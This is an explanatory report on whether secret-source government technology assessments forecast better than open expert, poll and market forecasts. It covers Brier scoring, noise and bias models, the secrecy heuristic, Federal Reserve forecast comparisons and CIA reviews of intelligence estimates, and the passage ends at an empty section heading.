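# Do classified government technology assessments forecast better than open expert and market forecasts?

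## What is being compared, and how are forecasts scored?

Intelligence agencies judge how soon a rival will have a new missile or a powerful AI system, drawing on intercepted messages, satellite photographs and agents' reports that the public never sees. Academics, companies, hobbyist forecasters and people betting on markets make judgements on many of the same subjects from open sources. A classified assessment is a government judgement about present or future facts that rests on secret sources and that only people with a security clearance may read. An open forecast is one made without access to classified material. The question is whether secret sources make government forecasts more accurate.

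Whether classified assessments forecast better than open ones matters to anyone deciding whose AI forecast to trust. In November 2026, Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that experts think superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, may arrive as soon as 2027. Two months earlier, by contrast, Klippenstein (2026), in *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?*, had told readers to "Listen to the spy agencies", whose public report on threats doesn't mention superintelligence. Official judgement on AI also gained weight in Washington in October, when Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton took over the White House's AI portfolio, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*. If secret information improves forecasts, outsiders have a reason to defer to official judgements even when they cannot see the evidence; otherwise, an open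 forecaster with a good track record may be the better guide.

### Who makes the forecasts, and what they can see

The most prominent classified product in the United States is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE). *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) describes it as a corporate text, which representatives of all the relevant agencies usually write together and which reflects the views of the intelligence community (the US intelligence agencies as a whole). There are also many smaller products, such as the President's Daily Brief and memoranda that answer a single policymaker's question. Cleared analysts write these products. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a rulebook from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, tells them to use all the relevant information available,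 so in principle they can know everything an open forecaster knows, as well as what is in classified material.

Intelligence agencies also publish unclassified assessments. ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), released in March 2026, deals mainly with the year ahead and has short sections on AI and quantum computing. The National Intelligence Council, which prepared it, had access to secrets but left them out of the public text, and offers policymakers more "in a classified setting". The assessment contains little that can be scored. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) highlighted the assessment's descriptions of AI as a "defining technology for the 21st century" and of China as "the most capable competitor", and no later event could clearly prove either description wrong. The council's *Global Trends*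 reports, also public, look much further ahead.

An expert survey asks specialists for their opinions, often only once. Most respondents work from public sources, though an employee of an AI company may know about an unreleased model. That is also privileged information, meaning information that one group of forecasters has and others lack. Surveys of officials are easy to mistake for government assessments. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans...*, described a survey about the risk of losing control of AI in which nearly half of the respondents serve or have served in the Defense Department. Some of them may well have read secret reports on the subject, but they gave personal opinions rather than their agencies' agreed judgement.

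In a prediction poll, people state probabilities directly, usually on a website where they can revise them as news arrives, and a formula combines the answers. The Good Judgment Project collected most of its forecasts this way. The project began in 2011 as part of a series of tournaments sponsored by the intelligence community's research agency, according to *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, by Friedman, Baker and colleagues. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, for example, one dollar if an event happens, so a price of 62 cents works as a probability of 62%. A trader who thinks the probability is 75% can express that view by buying at 62 cents, which pushes the price up. Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi*, names Polymarket and Kalshi as today's popular platforms.

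The Intelligence Community Prediction Market (ICPM) ran on a classified network, where cleared staff traded with play money. It produced forecasts through trading, as Polymarket does, but its traders could use the kind of classified information that goes into a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE). This makes it unusually useful for separating the effect of the forecasting method from the effect of the information.

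### Present facts and future events

Outside the agencies, "estimate" tends to mean a prediction. Friedman and Zeckhauser use the word for any published judgement under uncertainty, including one about the current situation. Their example is the 2007 NIE on Iran, which concluded that the country had halted its nuclear weapons programme. The halt had either already happened or not when the analysts wrote, but they lacked the evidence to be certain. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman (2010), in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, reserve "forecast" for statements about future occurrences, and this report follows that usage where the difference matters.

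The difference between finding out a hidden fact and forecasting a future one matters a good deal for technology, because a single subject raises both kinds of question. Somebody already knows how many missiles a country has today, and a photograph or a stolen document may come close to settling it, but the number it will have in ten years depends on budgets, failed tests and decisions that nobody has yet taken. Likewise, whether a laboratory has already trained an AI model that can do a certain task is a present fact hidden from outsiders, but spying can't reveal whether any laboratory will manage it by 2030. An agency could be excellent at finding out what exists and only average at forecasting what will, and one report often contains both kinds of judgement.

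### Scoring a probability

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. Write *p* for the probability a forecaster states and *o* for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The score is the average of the squared gaps over all *N* questions:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better. In Friedman and Zeckhauser's example, a forecast of 70% scores (1 − 0.70)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0 − 0.70)² = 0.49 if it does not. A forecaster who says 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens.

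Absolute error is the gap between *p* and *o*, so the same 70% forecast scores 0.30 if the event happens and 0.70 if it doesn't. It is easier to read than the Brier score, but it rewards exaggeration. If a forecaster believes an event is 70% likely, stating 70% gives an expected absolute error of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while stating 100% gives only 0.30. Under the Brier score, stating 70% gives the lower expected score, 0.21 against 0.30. Statisticians call a scoring rule "proper" when forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe.

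Neither number shows why a forecaster did well or badly, so researchers separate calibration from discrimination. Forecasts are well calibrated if, for example, events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. They discriminate well if events that happen get clearly higher probabilities than events that don't. Friedman and Zeckhauser imagine a meteorologist who forecasts a 10% chance of rain every day in a place where it rains every tenth day. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella because every day gets the same probability.

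An invented example shows how much the two can differ. Three forecasters answer five questions about what one country will do within a year.

| Within a year, will the country... | Outcome | Ada | Ben | Cora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fly a new type of missile? | yes | 40% | 80% | 90% |
| orbit a new kind of radar satellite? | yes | 40% | 80% | 10% |
| connect a fusion plant to its grid? | no | 40% | 20% | 10% |
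| break a standard code with a quantum computer? | no | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| train an AI model above a set size? | no | 40% | 20% | 90% |
| **Brier score** | | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| **Average absolute error** | | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| **Average calibration gap** | | 0 points | 20 points | 30 points |

Ada is the best calibrated, because she gave every event a 40% chance and two out of five happened. But her forecasts don't distinguish the missile from the fusion plant. Ben is less well calibrated, because the events he gave 80% all happened and the events he gave 20% never did, so each forecast was 20 points too timid. He is still by far the most accurate, since all his forecasts were on the correct side of 50%. Cora made bold forecasts, and two were badly wrong. The Brier score penalizes large errors heavily and ranks her last, whereas absolute error ranks her ahead of Ada.

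The Brier score splits exactly into parts that show this. Group together the questions to which a forecaster gave the same probability. The calibration part is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the frequency in each group. The discrimination part is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency, here 40%. The score equals the calibration part, minus the discrimination part, plus a remainder that depends only on how often events happened overall: 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. For Ada that gives 0 − 0 + 0.24. For Ben it gives 0.04 − 0.24 + 0.24, and for Cora about 0.097 − 0.007 + 0.24. (Five questions are of course far too few to tell skill from luck. Real studies need dozens at least, and preferably hundreds.)

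Because of that remainder, scores on different sets of questions are not comparable. The best possible forecast for a fair coin toss is 50%, which scores 0.25. The best possible forecast that the top card of a shuffled deck is an ace is one in 13, which scores about 0.07 on average. Friedman and Zeckhauser use these examples to point out that the card forecaster has an easier subject but no more skill than the coin forecaster.

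Studies also score forecasts on different scales. Some add up the squared errors for every possible answer, "no" as well as "yes", so their scores run from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) gives an example in which a forecaster assigns 75% to the outcome that occurs and scores (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. The same forecast scores 0.0625 on the 0-to-1 scale. For yes-or-no questions, scores on the 0-to-2 scale are twice as high, so always forecasting 50% scores 0.5 instead of 0.25. A score of 0.3 is therefore fairly good on the 0-to-2 scale, but on the 0-to-1 scale it is worse than always forecasting 50%.

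Some intelligence analysts object to scoring altogether. Lehner and colleagues often heard the argument that a warning may lead a government to act and prevent the predicted event, so the forecast counts as a miss. This objection has some force for classified assessments, because their readers have the power to intervene. It is much weaker for a question such as whether a foreign laboratory will finish a machine that the US government can do little to stop.

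### Forecasts in words

Scoring forecasts this way requires numerical probabilities, but intelligence reports mostly describe likelihood in words. Friedman and colleagues recount the best-known misunderstanding this has caused. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%. They wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took as encouragement.

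Directive 203 assigns each term a probability range to prevent such misunderstandings. Analysts may use either of two parallel sets of terms.

| First set | Second set | Range |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
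| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

The ranges are wide enough to make scoring difficult. If an analyst calls an event "likely" and it happens, the Brier score is 0.20 if the analyst meant 55% and 0.04 if the analyst meant 80%. If the event does not happen, the score is between 0.30 and 0.64.

The directive distinguishes likelihood, which describes the event, from confidence, which describes how good the analyst's basis for the judgement is. One can be highly confident that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. ODNI therefore forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, but Friedman and colleagues found that many foreign policy analysts seem to use the two interchangeably. Not all analysts use the scale. A former analyst, writing in The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, recalled writing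 and editing thousands of assessments, only a tiny percentage of which followed the framework. This is one person's recollection, but it is consistent with the many reports in which things "could" or "may" happen. Lehner and colleagues suspect that analysts later remember a "may" as having meant "probably" if the event occurred and "probably not" if it did not.

Scorers have several ways to turn verbal probabilities into numbers. The simplest is to take the midpoint of the range each term covers, so that "likely" becomes 67.5%. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, used a fixed number for each term. In an example Mandel later gave in Policy Options, "very unlikely" stands for one in ten.

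Lehner and colleagues instead used imputed probabilities, which are numbers that readers assign to forecasts written only in words. One of their cases was a 2007 NIE on Iraq, which stated that the involvement of outside actors was "not likely to be a major driver of violence". Five reviewers read the estimate and put the implied probability that outsiders would not be a major driver at 80, 85, 75, 85 and 70%, an average of 79%. Other experts, who had not seen the forecast, then judged what had actually happened. One judged the forecast definitely false, which would give it a Brier score of 0.62. Another could not answer, which shows that vague wording can make the outcome, as well as the probability, hard to determine.

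When readers agree, as they did here, their average is a fair account of what a policymaker would have understood from the text. When they disagree widely, Lehner and colleagues treat the spread as evidence that the sentence had very little predictive content. Even when readers agree, the report's authors may have had a different number in mind. Readers' own opinions can also affect their estimates, since someone who already expects a war may read an ambiguous paragraph as predicting one. Readers therefore add some noise, or random scatter unrelated to the outcome, to an imputed probability.

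### What else differs besides the secrets

Cleared analysts at an intelligence agency have read material that open forecasters have not, but the two groups usually differ in three other ways too. If a study finds that one group forecasts better, access to information is the obvious explanation but not the only possible one.

The forecasters and their incentives differ. Tournaments and markets attract volunteers who like forecasting, and an organiser can pick the most accurate, known as superforecasters, for the next round. An agency has to use the staff it has. A trader loses money on a bad forecast, while Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that agencies that do not track accuracy end up rewarding analysts for the volume of their work or for pleasing their superiors.

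The forecasts also differ in how they combine judgements. Agencies produce a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) through drafting, review and negotiation. Poll organisers apply a formula to hundreds of separate answers, and a market combines traders' judgements through its price. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) set out four ways to improve geopolitical forecasts, none of which requires classified information: better forecasters, psychological interventions, statistical algorithms and finer response scales.

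Finally, the questions differ. Officials chose more than 200 questions for the intelligence community's tournament, and *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) lists subjects ranging from the price of Brent crude oil to clashes in the East China Sea. Each question needed an answer that a referee could check, whereas a policymaker who commissions an NIE may ask about something vague, distant or unprecedented. Market traders can also skip questions they find hard, but analysts with an assigned subject cannot.

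To isolate the value of classified information, an experimenter would give similar people the same questions and method but let only half of them read it. Comparing the ICPM with a public poll on identical questions doesn't isolate that value, because the people and the method differ as well as the information.

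## When should secret information make a forecast better?

Suppose that test used events that happen 30% of the time. An open forecaster who knows only this base rate does best by forecasting 30% every time. The squared error is 0.49 when the event happens and 0.09 when it doesn't, so the expected Brier score is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21.

A cleared forecaster also reads a secret signal, say an agent's report, that is right 80% of the time. In 100 such cases, the event happens 30 times, and the agent correctly reports 24 of them. In the other 70 cases, the agent raises 14 false alarms. So 24 of the 38 positive reports are right, and after a positive report the forecaster should say 63%. Six of the 62 negative reports are wrong, so after a negative report the forecaster should say about 10%. These forecasts have an expected Brier score of about 0.143, which is 0.067, or roughly a third,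 lower than the original score of 0.21.

The forecaster has to combine the report with the base rate to get the full gain. Someone who just repeats the agent's reliability, stating 80% after a positive report and 20% after a negative one, scores 0.16 and loses a quarter of the gain. The quality of the source matters even more. If the agent is right only 60% of the time, the best possible score is 0.203, and the report improves the forecast by only about a tenth as much as before.

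### How random error cancels the gain

People don't state probabilities with this precision. An analyst might say 75% on Monday and 50% on Thursday after reading the same file. If such errors average out to zero and have nothing to do with the outcome, they add their variance to the expected score:

Expected Brier score = score without noise + (standard deviation of the noise)²

A standard deviation of about 26 percentage points adds 0.26², or 0.067, which is everything the secret was worth. The cleared analyst now scores 0.21, no better than someone who has read nothing and says 30% every time. (A forecast of 10% cannot fall by 26 points, so the errors around it would have to be lopsided, with many small misses downwards and a few large ones upwards.)

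Averaging forecasts is the easiest way to reduce noise. If *n* forecasters make independent errors of the same typical size, the error variance of their average is 1/*n* that of a single forecaster. The table gives the expected Brier scores when each forecaster has 26 points of noise.

| What the forecasters know | One person | Average of 10 | Average of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate only | 0.277 | 0.217 | 0.211 |
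| Base rate and secret signal | 0.210 | 0.149 | 0.143 |

A hundred people without the secret almost exactly match one analyst who has it. Real crowds can do better, since their members know more than the base rate and know different things. But in every column, the secret still improves the forecast by the full 0.067. So a crowd beating a cleared analyst doesn't show that the analyst's secrets were worthless. The agency might have done much better by asking ten analysts separately and averaging their answers.

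This example depends heavily on the forecasters' errors being independent. If the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten people leaves a noise penalty of 0.037 instead of 0.007, and averaging a thousand still leaves half of the original penalty. Colleagues who trained together and have discussed the same draft probably make more similar errors than strangers do.

### What makes real forecasters accurate

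The 26 points are invented, but *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) presents a statistical model, BIN, for estimating how much of real forecasters' error comes from noise and how much from missing information. Bias is a systematic tendency to state probabilities that are too high or too low. Information is the part of a forecaster's judgement that varies with the outcome, and noise is the part that varies independently of it.

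They illustrate this with a researcher who tosses a fair coin twice and asks for the probability of two heads. Someone with no other information should say 25%. Someone who learns the first toss should say 0% after tails and 50% after heads, and this variation is information. If a forecaster instead hears the result of an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first one, the forecasts still jump between 0% and 50%, but the jumps are noise. A forecaster who wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time says 36%, and this error is bias. Information can be told apart from noise only over many questions, by checking whether the jumps match the outcomes.

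Formally, the model gives each event a hidden total, *Z\**, of all the signals for and against it, including signals that don't exist yet. The event happens if the total is above zero. The forecaster has an impression of that total, *Z*, and the three components are:

- Bias = average of *Z* − average of *Z\**
- Information = covariance of *Z* and *Z\**
- Noise = variance of *Z* − covariance of *Z* and *Z\**

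The model fixes the variance of *Z\** at 1, so information ranges from 0 to 1. A forecaster with information of 1 and no bias or noise would foresee every outcome. The model also assumes that forecasters do not know their own bias and noise, since otherwise they would correct for them.

Satopää and colleagues applied the model to the Good Judgment Project's forecasts from 2011 to 2015. They used forecasts made 30 days before the answer was known, on yes-or-no questions that were open for at most 180 days. "Yes" meant a change from the status quo, which happened about a fifth of the time. On the same 140 questions, untrained individuals compared with superforecasters as follows.

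| | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score (0-to-1 scale) | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Bias | 0.36 | −0.09 |
| Information | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Noise | 1.02 | 0.28 |

Superforecasters were better on all three components. About half of the modelled improvement in the Brier score came from lower noise, a third from lower bias and only a sixth from more information, so their advantage came more from consistency than from reading the news better. These shares are averages over all six orders in which the components can be changed, because the effect of changing one depends on the other two.

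The effect of a short course in probabilistic reasoning is easier to isolate, because the project assigned people to it at random, whereas superforecasters were selected for their performance and worked in teams. Among people forecasting alone, the course left information at 0.34 but cut noise from 0.91 to 0.70, although it was designed to reduce bias. The Brier score fell from 0.21 to 0.19, so the course improved forecasts without giving people new facts about the world.

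Satopää and colleagues also estimated that eliminating noise would cut the typical comparison group's Brier score by roughly half, while perfect information would cut it by about a quarter. Perfect information includes events that haven't happened yet, so no set of classified files could provide all of it. These results don't measure the value of secrets, because nearly everyone was working from open sources. One stolen document might raise the information component by more than years of newspaper reading. The noise estimate may also include some systematic errors that the model fails to describe, although the researchers tested for this with simulated data.

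The benefit of a crowd depends on how its forecasts are combined. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. Prediction markets and more complex formulas also reduced bias and drew more information from participants, but none of these methods can recover a fact that no participant knows.

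### Secrets and mysteries

Intelligence analysts often use "secrets" for facts that exist now but are hidden, and "mysteries" for outcomes that nobody knows yet. In the BIN model, mysteries correspond to signals that are not yet available, which Satopää and colleagues call aleatory uncertainty.

Most technology forecasts depend on both hidden facts and outcomes that are still undecided, in widely varying proportions. Suppose a country may have a hidden weapons programme, and has a 60% chance of building a weapon within five years if the programme exists and a 5% chance if it doesn't. An outsider who thinks the programme is as likely as not should forecast 32.5%, for an expected Brier score of 0.219. An agency that knows for certain whether the programme exists would improve that to 0.144, a large gain from one fact. The remaining error comes from uncertainty about whether the country will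 build a weapon.

Suppose instead that the forecast is about whether half of a country's households will own some new civilian device in ten years, and a spy learns whether the leading manufacturer's secret prototype works. The chance of reaching half of households is 35% if the prototype works and 25% if it doesn't, and outsiders again give even odds that it works. Outsiders should forecast 30% and expect to score 0.21, while the spy's employers can expect to score 0.2075. Knowing for certain whether the prototype works improves the expected score by only 0.0025, because the outcome depends mostly on later prices, rival products and the choices of millions of buyers.

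These numbers are invented, but the reasoning applies generally. Secret information improves a forecast to the extent that the outcome depends on it, so it usually helps more with a weapon close to completion than with one that a government has only begun to consider. A stolen ten-year plan is good evidence of what officials intend today, but weaker evidence of what will exist in ten years, because governments abandon plans.

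Secret information can be unreliable because the people who hold the secrets try to mislead others. *Review of Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2023) describes how Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran who wrote about analysts' thinking, separated the "inherent" uncertainty of complex issues from the "induced" uncertainty that an adversary creates through denial and deception. The forecaster in the worked example knew that the agent was right 80% of the time, but a real analyst has to estimate an agent's accuracy, and a rival government may be trying to make that estimate wrong.

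### Overrating a secret

An analyst who overestimates an agent's reliability can forecast worse than someone with no secret information. Suppose the agent is right 60% of the time but the analyst assumes 80%. Depending on the agent's report, the analyst then forecasts 63% or 10%, when the correct figures are 39% and 22%. The expected Brier score is 0.238, compared with 0.21 for ignoring the report and using the base rate.

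Some evidence suggests that people give secrets too much weight. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) describes three experiments on whether people treat secrecy as a sign of quality. In the first, according to a press account, *how secrecy can distort data* (2013), 97 Americans recruited online played State Department advisers. They read one favourable and one unfavourable fact about each of four foreign politicians and rated, from 1 to 5, whether the United States should support the politician's campaign. Some participants were told that the unfavourable facts had been classified and the favourable ones public, and others were told the reverse. The average rating was 2.53 when the unfavourable facts were secret and 3.01 when the favourable ones were.

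The second experiment used real government papers from the 1990s about a sale of military aircraft from Belarus to Peru. Fifty-six students read one paper from the State Department and one from the National Security Council, one of which was stamped to show that it had once been secret. They rated the quality of the council's paper at an average of 8 out of 11 when it carried the stamp and 6.89 when it didn't. Across both papers, the effect was about half as large, with ratings averaging 7.46 with the stamp and 6.93 without it (Richey, 2013, *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?*).

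In the third experiment, participants read a council document and also judged the council's actions. Those who believed the document had been secret rated it as more useful, important and accurate, and considered the actions more prudent and wise, according to extracts from *Secret Information Is More Trusted*. This result may be the most relevant of the three for anyone deciding whether to defer to official forecasts, because it concerns people's trust in decisions that others base on secrets.

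Heuer objected in a comment on Richey's summary that preferring secret information is an error only if it is no better than public information. The objection is fair, since an intercepted order may well be more reliable than a newspaper's guess about it. The experiments varied only the label on identical text, so they show that people use secrecy as a cue but not that the cue misleads them in practice. The participants were students and members of the public, and analysts who handle classified reports every day may have learned how bad some of them are. The samples were also small, and there seems to be no published direct replication. The most similar study is an online experiment described in *Hacking the discourse*, which found that people consider leaked emails generally more credible than other anonymously sourced political information. Leaks differ from classified reports, so this only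 loosely supports the finding that people use secrecy as a cue.

### The Federal Reserve's private forecasts

Economists have decades of data on a similar question. Before each meeting on interest rates, staff at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, forecast inflation and growth in a document once called the Greenbook and now the Tealbook. The Fed keeps it from the public for five years. Commercial forecasters predict the same numbers at about the same time without seeing it.

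Romer and Romer (1996), in *Federal Reserve Private Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates*, tested whether the confidential forecasts contained anything that commercial forecasters would have wanted to know. They estimated an equation of this form:

Actual inflation − private forecast = *a* + *b* × (Fed forecast − private forecast)

If *b* is 0, the Fed's forecast adds nothing to the private one. If *b* is 1, inflation differs from the private forecast, on average, by the full gap between the two forecasts. If the private forecast is 4% and the Fed's is 5%, the best guess is then 5% (leaving aside the constant *a*), and one can ignore the private forecast.

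The much-cited article *Federal Reserve Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates* (2000) compared Fed forecasts from 1965 to 1991 with forecasts from three commercial sources. For inflation, Romer and Romer found that *b* was typically between 1 and 1.5 for quarters beyond the current one. The result held when they left out the early 1980s, when the Fed had correctly predicted a sharp fall in inflation that others missed. It also held when they put the Fed at a disadvantage by using its forecast from a month earlier. The Fed's staff had an advantage on economic growth too, though the estimates of *b* varied more.

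Romer and Romer concluded that the Fed forecast better probably because its staff were better at interpreting information, helped by far more resources than even the largest commercial forecaster had. They thought access to unpublished facts was an unlikely explanation. The Fed received most statistics only a few days before the public did, which should help most with the current quarter, but its advantage lasted for many quarters ahead. Advance knowledge of interest-rate decisions was not a good explanation either, because those decisions take at least three or four quarters to affect inflation and the Fed's inflation forecasts were already better at one or two. Inside information probably helped only with forecasts of growth in the current quarter, since the Fed itself compiles the index of industrial production. The best-known case of a government body outpredicting the market therefore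 seems to be due more to skill and staffing than to secret information.

The Fed's advantage did not hold up well either. In *Federal Reserve Information During the Great Moderation*, D'Agostino and Whelan found that between 1992 and 2001 the Fed was ahead only on inflation and only over very short horizons. *The Superiority of Greenbook Forecasts and the Role of Recessions* found that the Fed's advantage on economic activity before 1992 came from recessions and disappeared when they were excluded. Hoesch, Rossi and Sekhposyan (2019), in *Has the information channel of monetary policy disappeared?*, followed the forecasts through 2015, let the Fed's contribution change over time, and found that the short-range advantage had gone as well. The turning points coincided with changes in how the Fed communicated with the public, and they think that greater openness may explain the decline.

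Studies disagree about whether Federal Reserve staff still forecast inflation better than private forecasters. *Revisiting the greenbook's relative forecasting performance* compared the data and methods of earlier studies and concluded that the Fed's lead had shrunk but was still prominent, especially at longer horizons. The most recent comparison, Chudik and Martínez García's *Fed's forecasting edge ebbed prepandemic, persisted in downside inflation surprises*, matched 318 staff forecasts from 1980 to 2019 of consumer-price inflation over the next year against the consensus of private forecasters. The average squared error was 1.63 for the staff and 1.58 for the private consensus. The staff did better early in the period and generally worse from the early 2000s. Any remaining advantage must be modest or depend on the price index and horizon chosen.

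A simple average of the staff and private forecasts did best, with an error of 1.54, but the improvement was small. The three figures imply that the staff and private errors had a correlation of about 0.92, so when inflation surprised the Fed, it usually surprised private forecasters too. This is to be expected if most of the error came from events that nobody could have known about yet.

The Fed's record is a poor guide to technology forecasting in several respects. Its staff predict the same few numbers many times a year and soon learn how they did, which gives them a chance to improve that an analyst forecasting a rival's first quantum computer will never get. Economists could estimate *b* only because of this repetition. Fed staff also work mostly from statistics that everyone will soon see. A foreign government hides its missile tests, so an agency that detects one may know something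 that even a very skilled forecaster could not learn from open sources. The reason for the decline may not apply to intelligence agencies either. The Fed chose to tell the public more about its thinking, while intelligence agencies have strong reasons to keep protecting what they know and how they learned it.

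## How accurate are classified forecasts when someone keeps score?

Intelligence agencies have graded their own forecasts only occasionally and have published few of the results. The first sustained attempt in the United States began in 1955. The agencies already wrote "postmortems" on National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), but these listed gaps in the evidence and did not assess whether the judgements were right. That April the heads of the agencies agreed to add "validity studies", in which reviewers compared an estimate with what had happened since, usually after six months to a year. By 1962 reviewers had completed about 150 studies, covering more than 200 estimates.

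### The validity studies

When an estimate was due for revision, the agencies that had contributed to it critiqued the old version, and the Board of National Estimates merged their critiques. The authors were therefore largely assessing their own work. They loosely sorted judgements into those that had proved right, those that had proved wrong and those that could not yet be checked. They seem to have had no common standard for calling a judgement "valid", and their summaries gave no counts or percentages.

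In 1958 Abbot Smith, the deputy head of the office that produced the estimates, reviewed more than 80 NIEs on the Soviet Union to see which judgements had come true. He thought most of the hundreds of judgements were sound, but he could be certain about comparatively few. Sometimes the evidence never became available. In other cases American policy had changed the outcome. A 1955 estimate, for example, suggested that Brazil would move further to the left, and reviewers attributed its more moderate course partly to US economic aid.

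Most of the studies concluded that the estimates' main judgements had been right. Reviewers were sometimes blunt about failures, such as a 1956 estimate that gave a somewhat better than even chance of a settlement in Algeria within 12 months. But in one study, reviewers excused a 1956 estimate of Soviet science for missing specific developments, on the grounds that intelligence "does not expect to predict" them.

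Smith listed three serious errors in the Soviet estimates. Analysts had failed to foresee the Soviet move into the Middle East in late 1955, the 1956 upheavals in Eastern Europe, and how Soviet policy would change after Stalin's death. He blamed the most important errors on a resistance to the idea that the Soviet bloc would change at all. Many of the other studies fit this diagnosis, since their reviewers often traced mistakes to underrating nationalism and popular unrest. Because most things stay the same from one year to the next, a forecaster who expects little change can be right most of the time and still miss the events that matter most.

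Sherman Kent, who ran the office, recalled that reviewers could tell good estimates from bad ones when the subject was measurable, such as economic growth or the date a new weapon would enter service, but had much less success with intangible subjects. Technology should therefore be one of the easier subjects to score. But the programme petered out, probably in late 1962, and Kent wrote that his office was "much relieved".

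### Is a batting average possible?

Smith (1969), in *On The Accuracy Of National Intelligence Estimates*, explained why he had given up on measuring the estimates' accuracy statistically. Nearly twenty years of NIEs contained at least 25,000 judgements, many of them in subordinate clauses. Many could not be checked, including all those about how other countries would respond to an American action that never took place. Others were neither right nor wrong. If analysts forecast 500 Soviet missiles and there turn out to be 510, few people would call that an error, but Smith saw no obvious point at which a larger difference would count as one.

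Smith also doubted that the answer would be worth having. Even if 95% of the judgements were right, most had been too easy to be proud of, and he compared the score to a professional baseball team's average against amateurs. Readers also respond to a document as a whole. The notorious September 1962 estimate on the Soviet build-up in Cuba never stated outright that the Soviet Union would probably not put missiles there, but Smith conceded that it gave that impression. A sentence-by-sentence audit could miss that mistake.

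Smith argued against a full audit but then did a small one. A senator had accused the agencies of repeatedly underestimating Soviet weapons, so Smith listed the new systems he considered most important and compared the forecasts with the outcomes. Some of his entries follow.

| Soviet weapon | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Jet medium bomber | 1953 | appeared in 1954 |
| Intercontinental missile | ready for series production about 1963, or 1960 at the earliest | operational in 1960 |
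| Anti-missile system | 1963–1966 | began operating in 1968 |
| New submarine-launched missile | 1967–1968 | operational in 1968 |

Smith concluded that NIEs had forecast every important Soviet weapon that appeared in the previous fifteen or twenty years, and that when they got a date wrong, it was usually too early. This is a respectable record for technology forecasts made several years ahead. But Smith chose the list himself and started mainly from weapons that had appeared, which leaves out any that the estimates predicted but the Soviet Union never built. Several of the forecasts also gave only a date by which the country "could" have a weapon, and almost no delay would prove such a forecast wrong.

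Friedman and Zeckhauser answered Smith and later sceptics in 2014. They thought the batting average was the wrong measure because a forecast, unlike a turn at bat, can be more or less close to the truth. Brier scores measure how close it is. They answered the complaint that every intelligence question is unique by saying that the aim is to measure the analysts, not the odds of any one event, and that unique questions are exactly the ones for which a government has to rely on analysts' judgement. If nobody can establish the outcome for some judgements, an agency can still score the others, just as baseball teams measure batting well even though they measure fielding badly.

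Friedman and Zeckhauser calculated that four people, each scoring one judgement a day, would have kept ahead of the 25,000 judgements. This is true only if the four worked every day of the year. At 250 working days a year they would need 25 years, though they could presumably score two judgements a day each. Friedman and Zeckhauser also suggested that analysts log their main judgements in a database as they submit each report, attaching a number to each for internal use even if the published text has only words.

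Their reply resolves most of Smith's practical objections, but his point about easy questions is harder to answer. Friedman and Zeckhauser proposed adjusting scores for how predictable the events were and giving priority judgements more weight, but someone has to decide what counts as predictable. Having other people forecast the same events is a more convincing test, but none of the reviews of NIEs had done that.

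### The 1967 estimates, five years later

The CIA's *1967's Estimative Record* (1972) reviewed the most important estimates of 1967 five years later, at the request of Richard Helms, the Director of Central Intelligence. It again gave no overall score, but it separated kinds of judgement more usefully than the earlier studies. Broad judgements about future capabilities had generally held up, as had specific judgements about capabilities that already existed in 1967. Forecasts of specific future capabilities and force levels were "a more chancy business", sometimes exactly right and sometimes far off.

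The reviewers explained that analysts usually had hard evidence of what existed in 1967, which fits the distinction between secrets and mysteries. The success of the broad judgements is less impressive because vague forecasts are hard to get wrong.

A later attempt to keep a running score of one year's political estimates proved "futile". Half of the predicted events were never resolved, and many of the rest had happened in a slightly different way or had been bound to happen. More recently, the agencies have kept records that outsiders cannot see. Michael Morell, a former acting director of the CIA, has said that the agency tracks its judgements and that the numbers look like fielding percentages, which are well above 90% in professional baseball. Outsiders cannot tell how hard the questions were without seeing them.

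### Scoring two declassified estimates

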